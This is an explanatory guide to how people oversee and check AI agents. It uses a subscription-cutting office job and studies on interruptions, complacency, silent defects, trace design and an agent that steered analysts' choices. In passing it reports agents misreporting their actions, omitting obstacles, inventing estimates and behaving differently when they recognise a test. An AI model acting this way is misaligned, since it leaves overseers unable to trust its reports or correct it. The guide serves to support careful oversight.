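|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches (35%) | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked (32%) |
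| To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To request missing passwords or access (12%) | They wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) |
| To get approval before acting (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

Only about a third of interruptions clearly corrected or informed the agent. Many of the others were ordinary ways of managing the work, such as stopping a slow process.

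The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor measure of safety. Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A good question is valuable because it can combine what the agent knows with what the person knows. The agent can see the vendor's warning about deleted projects, and the manager knows that the designer is on leave. If the agent asks, "The free plan keeps only three projects. Shall I continue?", the manager can consider both facts. If the agent didn't ask, the manager could interrupt for the same reason only if they happened to be looking at that page.

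Auto mode discourages such questions, but *Choose a permission mode* says Claude still asks when the user's request explicitly relies on Claude asking. So the manager should write the important questions into the request, for example: "Before each downgrade, tell me what the free plan removes and ask whether to go ahead."

### How supervision changes with experience

The same Anthropic study, published in February 2026, drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. One comparison covered people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

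More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The share of sessions with at least one interruption is much higher. If each session had 20 turns and each turn had an independent 9% chance of being interrupted, users would interrupt at least once in about 85% of sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because people who use an agent every day should learn where it tends to fail.

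But the figures would also fit growing complacency. Experienced users may have stopped checking most actions, and may interrupt mainly because the agent is slow or they have changed their minds. Suppose 100 turns in 1,000 contain a mistake worth stopping. One user interrupts 90 turns, 70 of which contain such a mistake. Another also interrupts 90, but only ten contain one. Both users interrupt 9% of turns, but the first catches 70% of the mistakes and the second catches 10%.

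The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed newcomers towards manual approval. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day, so these were unusually heavy users who may have worked differently from the start. Both rates are averages, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

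Results inside Anthropic are somewhat more encouraging. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a model judged the successes, and the agent itself was improving, so these results do not show whether staff became better or worse at catching its mistakes.

To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to plant mistakes and track for months how often the same users catch them. The experiment with 1,053 testers planted dangerous commands but followed each person only within a session.

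These levels are out of date. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, so a session without prompts may now reflect the default rather than the user's trust. The share of such sessions is probably now well above 40%, though a classifier reviews many of the actions. Some companies do not expect anyone to watch the agents work. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight and has them return finished code for review by morning.

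### Losing track of an automated system

The worry about complacency long predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave human operators least prepared when they are most needed. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises the argument, the more a system can do by itself, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation fade. The system handles the routine cases, leaving the operator to deal with rare failures they have had little practice handling.

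Part of this loss can happen within a single job. "Situation awareness" is a person's perception and understanding of what is going on around them. Endsley and Kiris (1995) described an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which operators of automated systems lose this awareness as they change from active participants into passive observers. Suppose the manager returns after 40 minutes to the agent's prompt, "Merge these two workspaces?" The manager has to work out from the trace why there are two and who uses each, which someone who had done the work by hand would already know.

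People can also lose skill over months of delegating. A manager who has not gone through the subscriptions personally for a year may no longer know which programs store client files, and so may miss a dangerous downgrade even with a full account of the current job. Regaining that skill usually takes practice, although better summaries can restore awareness of the job.

The manager can usually pause the agent and spend ten minutes reading what it has done. Many operators of older automated systems lack this advantage. A pilot, for example, cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to work out what the autopilot has done. Losing track of the agent is therefore less dangerous if it waits before doing anything irreversible.

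### Whether overseeing erodes the ability to oversee

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that extended use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them reliably, or, in its words, "oversight degrades the overseer". If this is right, a company cannot assume that a careful reviewer will still be careful after a year of supervising agents.

The paper cites research on endoscopists who had worked with AI during colonoscopies, students who relied on AI chatbots, and people whose brain connectivity was lower when they wrote essays with AI. It also cites developers' accounts of feeling distant from the code they have to review. Most of this evidence concerns people who used AI to help with a task, not people who supervised an agent for months. It gives good reason to expect that people lose skills they stop practising, but it does not show how many more of an agent's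 errors they would miss as a result.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that the two differ because a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Despite this difference, people might adapt by learning to ignore most of the trace and concentrate on a few dangerous steps.

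The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for producing confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which would make problems even harder for users to notice. The paper presents this as a risk, not an observed result, but developers still have good reason not to treat a user's approval as proof that the action was right.

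### Remedies and the evidence for them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* sorts its remedies into six groups. The examples from the subscription job are illustrative.

| Remedy | In the subscription job | Support the paper cites |
|---|---|---|
| Friction that makes people think | The manager lists the programs to keep before seeing the agent's proposals | Research on decisions made with AI advice, where such measures reduced overreliance but users may have liked them less |
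| Better-designed decisions | The agent presents all 12 downgrades together, with what each would remove | Mostly design research and guidance |
| Monitoring the overseer | The IT department plants a false request to cancel the accounting package | Research on clinicians' alert fatigue and on planted threats in airport baggage screening |
| Training and practice | The manager does the whole job by hand twice a year | Mostly research and commentary on how AI use affects thinking and skill |
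| Breaks, rotation and shifts | A colleague takes over the reviews every other month | Research on rest and vigilance, and on monitoring automated systems |
| Suitable roles and incentives | Someone who is not judged on the $2,000 target approves the downgrades | The account of effective oversight by Sterz and colleagues |

Friction, breaks and planted errors have the most direct support, though it comes mostly from settings other than agent oversight. Some of the design advice has little support. For example, the paper's only source for automated checks before human review is an online encyclopedia whose author is not publicly identified.

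Friction can also fail for the same reason as permission prompts. Shi and DiFranzo note that an interruption helps only when it makes people think, not when it becomes another habitual click. Writing a list of essential programs beforehand is harder to do without thinking than ticking a box marked "I have checked this."

Monitoring the overseer also carries risks. A record of how quickly the manager answers prompts could end up in a performance review, and people tend to adapt to whatever their employer measures. If the IT department flags every approval made in under 20 seconds, some people will wait 20 seconds before approving without reviewing the request any more carefully.

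An advantage of breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors is that they do not depend on the overseer's judgement at that moment. For example, a manager may not notice that they are tired, but a scheduled break can still prompt them to stop.

Staying in practice takes fairly little time for this job. With the more detailed plan, delegating the downgrades saves about 79 minutes a month, or nearly 16 hours a year. Doing them by hand in two months of the year would reduce that saving by a little over two and a half hours.

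### One manager, several agents

The manager may be tempted to run other agents at the same time, perhaps to book travel and sort invoices. Suppose the manager does nothing but answer the agents' questions, each agent asks five an hour, and each answer takes two minutes, including the time to remember what that agent is doing.

| Agents | Minutes per hour spent answering | Minutes left for watching | Watching time per agent |
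|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 minutes |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | None |

A manager who goes from one agent to five has 96% less time to watch each one. If a warning appears briefly at a random moment, the chance that the manager is looking at the right agent falls from about 83% to 3%.

These figures are probably optimistic, because switching between five jobs makes each question harder to answer. If an answer takes three minutes instead of two, five agents need 75 minutes of attention an hour. The manager could keep up by answering each question in one minute, but would have to read less before answering.

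Fewer questions would help, but only up to a point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people lose the ability to engage effectively when a system rarely needs them, and cites research by Cummings and colleagues (2013) on boredom and distraction among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. A manager who hears from five agents once a day may have little idea what any of them is doing.

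An agent wastes time while it waits for an answer, but it can delete files if it continues unwatched. Stopping before an irreversible step becomes more important as the manager runs more agents, because the manager will almost certainly be watching something else. The manager might reasonably have five agents collecting receipts and comparing prices at once, but should handle the downgrades one job at a time.

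## Checking the finished result

After making the downgrades, the agent sends the manager a spreadsheet with a short message: "I downgraded 12 unused programs. Your new monthly total is $1,940." The manager should decide soon whether to accept the work, because some vendors may erase a downgraded account's extra files after a few weeks.

There are four things the manager can inspect.

| What to inspect | In the subscription job | What it can miss |
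|---|---|---|
| The outcome itself | The design program's billing page shows the free plan | Whether anyone still needed the paid plan |
| The agent's summary | "I downgraded 12 unused programs" | Anything the agent misunderstood or left out |
| The trace | Screenshots of the pages the agent opened | Pages it never opened |
| An independent test | The designer tries to open last year's projects | Whatever the test does not cover |

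An independent test is a check that the manager chooses and that would turn out differently if the work were wrong.

### Why a matching summary is weak evidence

The quickest check is to compare the summary with the outcome. If the vendors' pages show 12 new free plans, the agent has reported its actions correctly. Agents sometimes misreport their actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people ordered a pizza through an agent. One participant believed a log that recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

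A match between an agent's summary and its finished work does not show that the agent understood the job. The agent bases both on the same information, so a misunderstanding usually affects both. For example, if an agent adding up costs overlooks a program that bills once a year, its spreadsheet and its summary will both omit that program and give the same wrong total.

Suppose 10 of 100 jobs contain a serious error. In two of them the agent misreports what it did, and in the other eight it misunderstood something but describes its actions accurately. Comparing the agent's summary with the outcome reveals only the two misreported jobs. Eight of the 98 jobs that match are still wrong, so a match reduces the chance of a serious error from 10% to about 8%.

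A summary can also mislead by omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of whether a model behaves as intended. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

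In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary work.

In the subscription job, the agent might skip a vendor because it could not get past a login page, and its message about 12 downgrades would still be true. The manager can reduce this risk by adding a line to the original request: "List every page you could not open, every program you skipped and every figure you estimated." OpenAI's result gives some reason to expect this to help, although it concerns a coding agent and instructions written by its developer. The agent would also be writing the list itself, so an empty list would not prove that nothing went wrong.

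### How often programmers find silent defects

A silent defect is an error in finished work that the available automatic checks do not reveal. In an experiment published in October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people find such errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks.

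The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the work, participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%.

One task was to turn a member's bills into a running total. The code had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. These three tests, with invented amounts, show why the error was easy to miss:

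| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The faulty code passes the second test, which seems well chosen because it checks one of the stated rules. Only the third test exposes the error. To choose that test, a person has to ask what a refund should do to the total. A person could also find the error by reading the code carefully.

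Nine of 12 people fixed this defect. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in a timetable task. The code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting then. People may think of refunds more readily than of exact boundaries. Because the defects varied so much in difficulty, the 39% average is not a general estimate of how well people check an agent's work.

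Still, a 39% catch rate is far below the 80% assumed in the break-even calculation for the subscription job. At 39%, the expected loss from downgrading plans rises from 1.2 minutes to 3.7, which hardly matters, but the expected loss from closing accounts rises from four hours to more than 12.

### Where the checks broke down

Most of the participants who missed a defect had made some effort to check. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond running the compulsory checks. The 43 failures break down as follows:

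| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| The person checked in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The person tested a particular risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| The person produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In about two thirds of the failures, the person left a particular requirement untested. One participant ran two sets of tests and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases, so the agent decided what those cases were. Dissanayake and colleagues do not object to agents writing tests, but the person needs to know what the tests cover and what they leave out.

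A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the code was required to treat them the same. The participant tried a mixture, and the code failed. In the office, the manager can test a particular risk by asking "Which of these programs has a user who is on leave?" and comparing the answer with the staff calendar. Asking "Are you sure these programs are unused?" is a more general check.

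Participants in the experiment fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to make additional checks in the second round, but were better at recognising defects. Some of the gain may come from practice and some from suspicion, since one participant began to think the questions might contain a trap. Office workers rarely get such prompt feedback, and the manager may learn of a bad downgrade only when a colleague complains.

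### Confidence, time and experience

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. On the timetable task, which all but one person got wrong, average confidence was 4.1.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. The manager may therefore learn more by asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than by asking "Am I sure?"

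Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and failed ones 5.8. More time helps if people use it to test the right thing, but this difference doesn't show that another five minutes of checking would have found the missed defects, because the extra time includes fixing the defects people found. People also spent less time on the billing task, where most of them succeeded, than on the timetable task (6.1 minutes against 8.7).

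How busy a person looks is also a poor guide to how well they are checking. Participants spent more of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success either, so an employer could not easily use sensors to tell who was checking properly.

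Programming skill was associated with success at fixing silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents was not associated with success. If the same is true of office work, knowing the company's software and contracts will help the manager more than a year of using agents.

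A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9.1%). Those 11 cases came from six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. Overall, people did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%), so the effect is uncertain. Still, if the manager finds an obvious mistake in the third row of the spreadsheet, it would be sensible to check all the remaining rows carefully, even if the next few are correct.

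### Whether a better trace helps

People might find more errors if the trace made them easier to see. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published three studies of this in February 2026. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype in which the user and the agent plan together.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace while the agent worked on three tasks at once. Leaving out runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the results were:

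| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a cart | 1 of 9 | The log and the cart did not match |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 5 of 10 | The agent usually did not scroll to the appetizer section |
| Compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family | 10 of 12 | The agent most often estimated a child's price it could not find |

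These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them, so they do not measure how often people caught the agent's mistakes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent made up an estimate of the child's price. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Others had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

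For the second study, the researchers made three shorter versions of the trace by hand and compared them. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct and could still consult the full trace. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study.

| Design | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 9 of 23 (39%) | 6.5 minutes |
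| Citation | A written explanation with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because "open the price page, read the prices, add them up" looks sensible even when the agent read the wrong price. The specification instead draws attention to the requirements the answer has to meet. But each design had different questions, and the best and worst designs differed by only six judgements, so easier questions could explain the difference.

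For the final study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a symbol showing whether the agent had met it, contradicted it or found too little information, and links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

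| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people catch errors faster, but they did not catch more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people using the new interface were more confident when they missed an error (4.8) than when they caught one (4.2).

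Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as effect sizes. Each is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and their times typically varied by about 62 seconds, which gives an effect size of 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The gain in speed is therefore medium, the rise in confidence when people missed an error is large (0.85), and the gain in accuracy is just below small (0.18).

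With only 12 participants, all these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for speed runs from a very large improvement (1.54) to a slight slowdown (0.12). For confidence when people missed an error, it runs from almost no increase (0.01) to a very large one (1.88). For accuracy, it runs from a medium loss (0.52) to a large gain (0.94). The study found no meaningful gain in accuracy, but it does not rule out that such an interface could help. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the two interfaces.

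The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick. Participants also often checked the arithmetic or compared the screenshots with the text, but missed an error elsewhere. The manager can still use a checklist of requirements, but should tick the items personally.

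### A checking procedure for the subscription job

Before opening the agent's spreadsheet, the manager should list the requirements again from the original request, because anyone who reads the spreadsheet first is likely to check only what is in it. Beside each requirement, the manager can write a test that would fail if the agent had not met it.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The total is under $2,000 a month before tax | Add up the charges, subtract refunds and divide annual fees by 12 |
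| Nobody loses a program they use | Ask the users of each downgraded program to do a normal task in it |
| No client files are gone | Open an old project in each program that held them |
| No account is closed | Log in to each account |
| The agent has agreed to no new contract | Read the renewal date and contract length on each billing page |

The manager should run these tests on the vendors' own pages and the card issuer's statement, because the agent's screenshots may be older than its last change and its spreadsheet may repeat a misreading. There are only 12 downgrades, so the manager can reasonably check all of them, starting with the vendors that delete files soonest. The $1,940 is a forecast until the next bill, when the lower charges will first appear on the card.

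To find missing entries, the manager should start with the card statement and look for each software charge in the spreadsheet. Reading down the spreadsheet can reveal wrong entries but not missing ones. One participant in the final Microsoft study described this problem: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." A full year of statements will include annual fees that a single month would miss. Programs bought through a reseller, or by employees who were later reimbursed, may not appear on the card under the vendor's name, so the manager should look for those separately.

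The spreadsheet might also list 40 subscriptions that the agent left unchanged. Mistakes there probably do less harm, so the manager can check a sample. If four of the 40 entries are wrong, a random sample of ten has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. If only one entry is wrong, the chance is 25%. A sample is useful for finding repeated mistakes but can easily miss a rare one, so the manager should not rely on it for anything irreversible. If the sample does include an error, such as an annual fee entered as a monthly one, the manager should look for the same error in the other 30 rows.

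All this might take 52 minutes: five for the requirements, 24 for the downgrades, ten for missing charges, ten for the sample and three for notes. The break-even calculation assumed only 20 minutes. Delegating the downgrades would still save time compared with doing them by hand, but about 47 minutes rather than 79. Later checks should be quicker because the manager can reuse the list of tests.

Finally, the manager should record what they did not check. The note might read, "I did not check 30 of the 40 unchanged subscriptions, or whether the video program's free plan keeps old recordings. The new charges are not visible yet, so I will look at the card statement on the 3rd." A colleague can then see which parts of the result still depend on the agent's report, and the manager knows when to finish the check.

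## How much the person must understand

The manager has checked the 12 downgrades and found nothing wrong. A colleague in sales then asks why the agent downgraded one video program and kept another that does nearly the same thing. The manager can show that nobody lost a program they use, but may not know why the agent preferred one to the other.

### Goal, choices and steps

A person who delegates a job might understand three different things about it.

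| What there is to understand | In the subscription job | Who usually knows it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and its context | Why the company needs to save money, which client contracts require it to keep files, who is on leave | The manager and colleagues |
| The choices made along the way | Treating a program as unused after 30 days instead of 90, or keeping one of two similar programs | The agent, and the manager if the agent mentions them |
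| The technical steps | Which menu on a vendor's page contains the billing settings | The agent |

Responsible delegation always requires the person to understand what they want, because the agent can reliably learn this only from them. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each had a short chat with Claude about their reading, then sent an agent to trade books for them. The agents traded well, but the results fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent agreed with its owner 61% of the time about which of two books was better, compared with 50% for guessing.

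A person rarely needs to understand every technical step, and seldom has time to. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Someone still has to understand any step that cannot be undone, such as closing an account.

The choices are harder to deal with because many look like technical steps. "No login for 30 days" determines whether the designer on parental leave keeps her program, even though it sounds like a database setting. A sensible rule is that the manager needs to understand any choice that could change the result for somebody if made differently.

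### Who makes the decisions in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that people already divide the work roughly this way. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

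The model also rated how well each user understood the task, whatever their job. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and noticing a case the script gets wrong. The figures below compare sessions of similar kind, value, subject and date.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
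|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after the session ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes. A background in software made less difference. There was firm evidence of success in about 30% of sessions for people in software jobs and about 26% for everyone else. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, programming skill did help people find silent defects.

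People who understood the subject did not necessarily follow every step the agent took. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for one from a novice.

The link between expertise and success may partly reflect how Anthropic measured them. Anthropic used a model to rate expertise, based partly on what users asked Claude to verify, and a user who asks for tests will also leave more evidence of success. The rating was also based on whether Claude tended to correct the user or the other way round, which may depend on how well the session was going. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the work.

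The 70% figure is also limited because it is unclear whose decision it was when Claude recommends an approach and the user replies "yes, do that". To find out how much an agent influences such decisions, researchers have to vary what it recommends.

### The trial with 50 analysts

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. The 50 participants practised causal inference, which means estimating from data what effect something had. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, which ran the model Claude Opus 4.8.

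They worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. According to the Chinese news report IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), it wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4%. The board had not said how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to choose. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced:

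| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare farms with and without the service, adjusting for known differences | Compare how much the two groups changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
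| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

The first decision, how to measure yield, can change the result. Suppose farms with the service use more fertiliser, which raises their yield per hectare by 6% and their costs per hectare by 4%. The 6% rise is well above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only 1.9% (1.06 ÷ 1.04), which is below it. Two analysts could therefore give the board opposite advice from the same data without either making a mistake. Yield per hectare is the better measure for a cooperative that is short of land, and yield per dollar for one that is short of cash.

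For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

On the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers had registered four measures of the agent's influence:

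| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option on the four analytical decisions | 72 percentage points | Below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicted with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | 53 points | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the agent's lean made no difference. The effect on the final recommendation is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

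But the agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier choices. The researchers could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the four coin flips for the analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the registered results, but the finding makes sense if each choice can move the estimate across the board's threshold.

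Many analysts did not seriously consider the alternatives. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that in 39% of decisions analysts neither took a position nor asked about other options. When an analyst had taken a position and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

### What the analysts said afterwards

Most analysts correctly remembered what they had decided. But when the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The recommendation was rated by 52% as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick, nobody guessed that someone had set the agent's position in advance, and analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

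These answers show that asking an author to explain a report won't tell a manager how much an agent influenced it. The answers aren't evidence of dishonesty, because people naturally repeat arguments they find convincing and usually justify a choice with reasons instead of naming whoever suggested it.

People overlook other influences in the same way. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers altered the prices on property listings. The altered prices swayed estate agents as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

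### How far the trial can be trusted

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced it. This is a reason to be cautious about the smaller effects, but it could hardly have produced a 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups.

The 86% also covers only people who used the agent. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a rather sensational Chinese report, says the researchers recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without the agent. Those 11 may have been the most independent. Including them would still give an overall figure of about 80% if they had matched the coin flips only half the time.

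It is less clear how well the result applies to ordinary work. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and an ordinary agent may push less. The trial used a single task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far they followed the agent, according to IT之家, but none of these is the same as knowing the subject. An office manager who knows the company well might resist more, but the trial did not test this.

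### Whether deferring is a mistake

The trial was designed so that neither option was wrong, so accepting the agent's choice was not an error. The analysts also had good reason to value the agent's help. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median analysis took 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without the agent, and they had chosen to, so the agent may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a cooperative would probably prefer a sound analysis based on the agent's choices to a flawed one based on the analyst's own.

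People also make arbitrary choices when they work without an agent. An analyst might use yield per hectare only because a former boss did. If a manager cannot explain why a cutoff of 90 days without a login is better than 30, the agent's suggestion may be as good as the manager's.

This defence works better for one decision than for thousands. When analysts choose for themselves, they will sometimes disagree, and their disagreement shows the board that the answer depends on a choice. When they all use the same agent, the board may no longer see that disagreement. The trial's agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no instructions to favour anything. Suppose that people choose the option an agent favours 86% of the time and that their four decisions are independent. About 55% of them (0.86^4) would make all four choices as the agent would, compared with 6% if they chose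 at random. A board that commissioned ten such reports might take their agreement as strong evidence, although much of it came from one developer's model.

Ordinary checking for errors would not reveal this, because there are none to find. The choice may also suit the developer better than the user, even if nobody intended it to. For example, an office agent might tend to keep programs it can operate easily.

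A second agent might expose some of these leanings. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) compared two coding agents under default and biased instructions. The biased instructions changed one agent's choices by at least 25 percentage points on 24 of 193 decisions about method, and the other agent's on two. The two agents' changes were uncorrelated, and some were probably due to chance. But if two agents give the manager different lists of programs to cut, the manager at least learns that there was a choice to make.

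Deferring is therefore reasonable when the choice affects little, or when the user knows about the alternative and does not mind which option the agent takes. It is much harder to defend when the user never learns of the alternative and the result affects other people.

### How often the stakes are high

In August 2026 Anthropic published findings from a study by Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab of about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May. In over half of them, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. They did so most often when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions.

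In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted, and they usually adapted its output instead of copying it. But they varied in how much of that output they understood. The analysts in the trial were also nominally directing the work, so directing work is poor evidence that someone knows which choices were made in it.

These were chats on the Claude website or app, and in many of them the person presumably still had to act on the answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the sample left out business customers and that Claude classified the conversations. It also warns that Claude will make a judgement about a conversation even when it has little information. "Over half" is therefore a rough figure, and it may not apply to office agents.

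### A test before reading the recommendation

The manager can check their own understanding with one question: before seeing the agent's recommendation, can they state the main choices, the alternative to each, and what would change their mind? This test is an inference from the evidence above, and the trial did not try it out. For the subscription job, the manager's answers might look like this:

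| Choice | Manager's first answer | Alternative | What would change the manager's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a program counts as unused | After 90 days without a login | After 30 days | Past records show that programs idle for 30 days stay idle |
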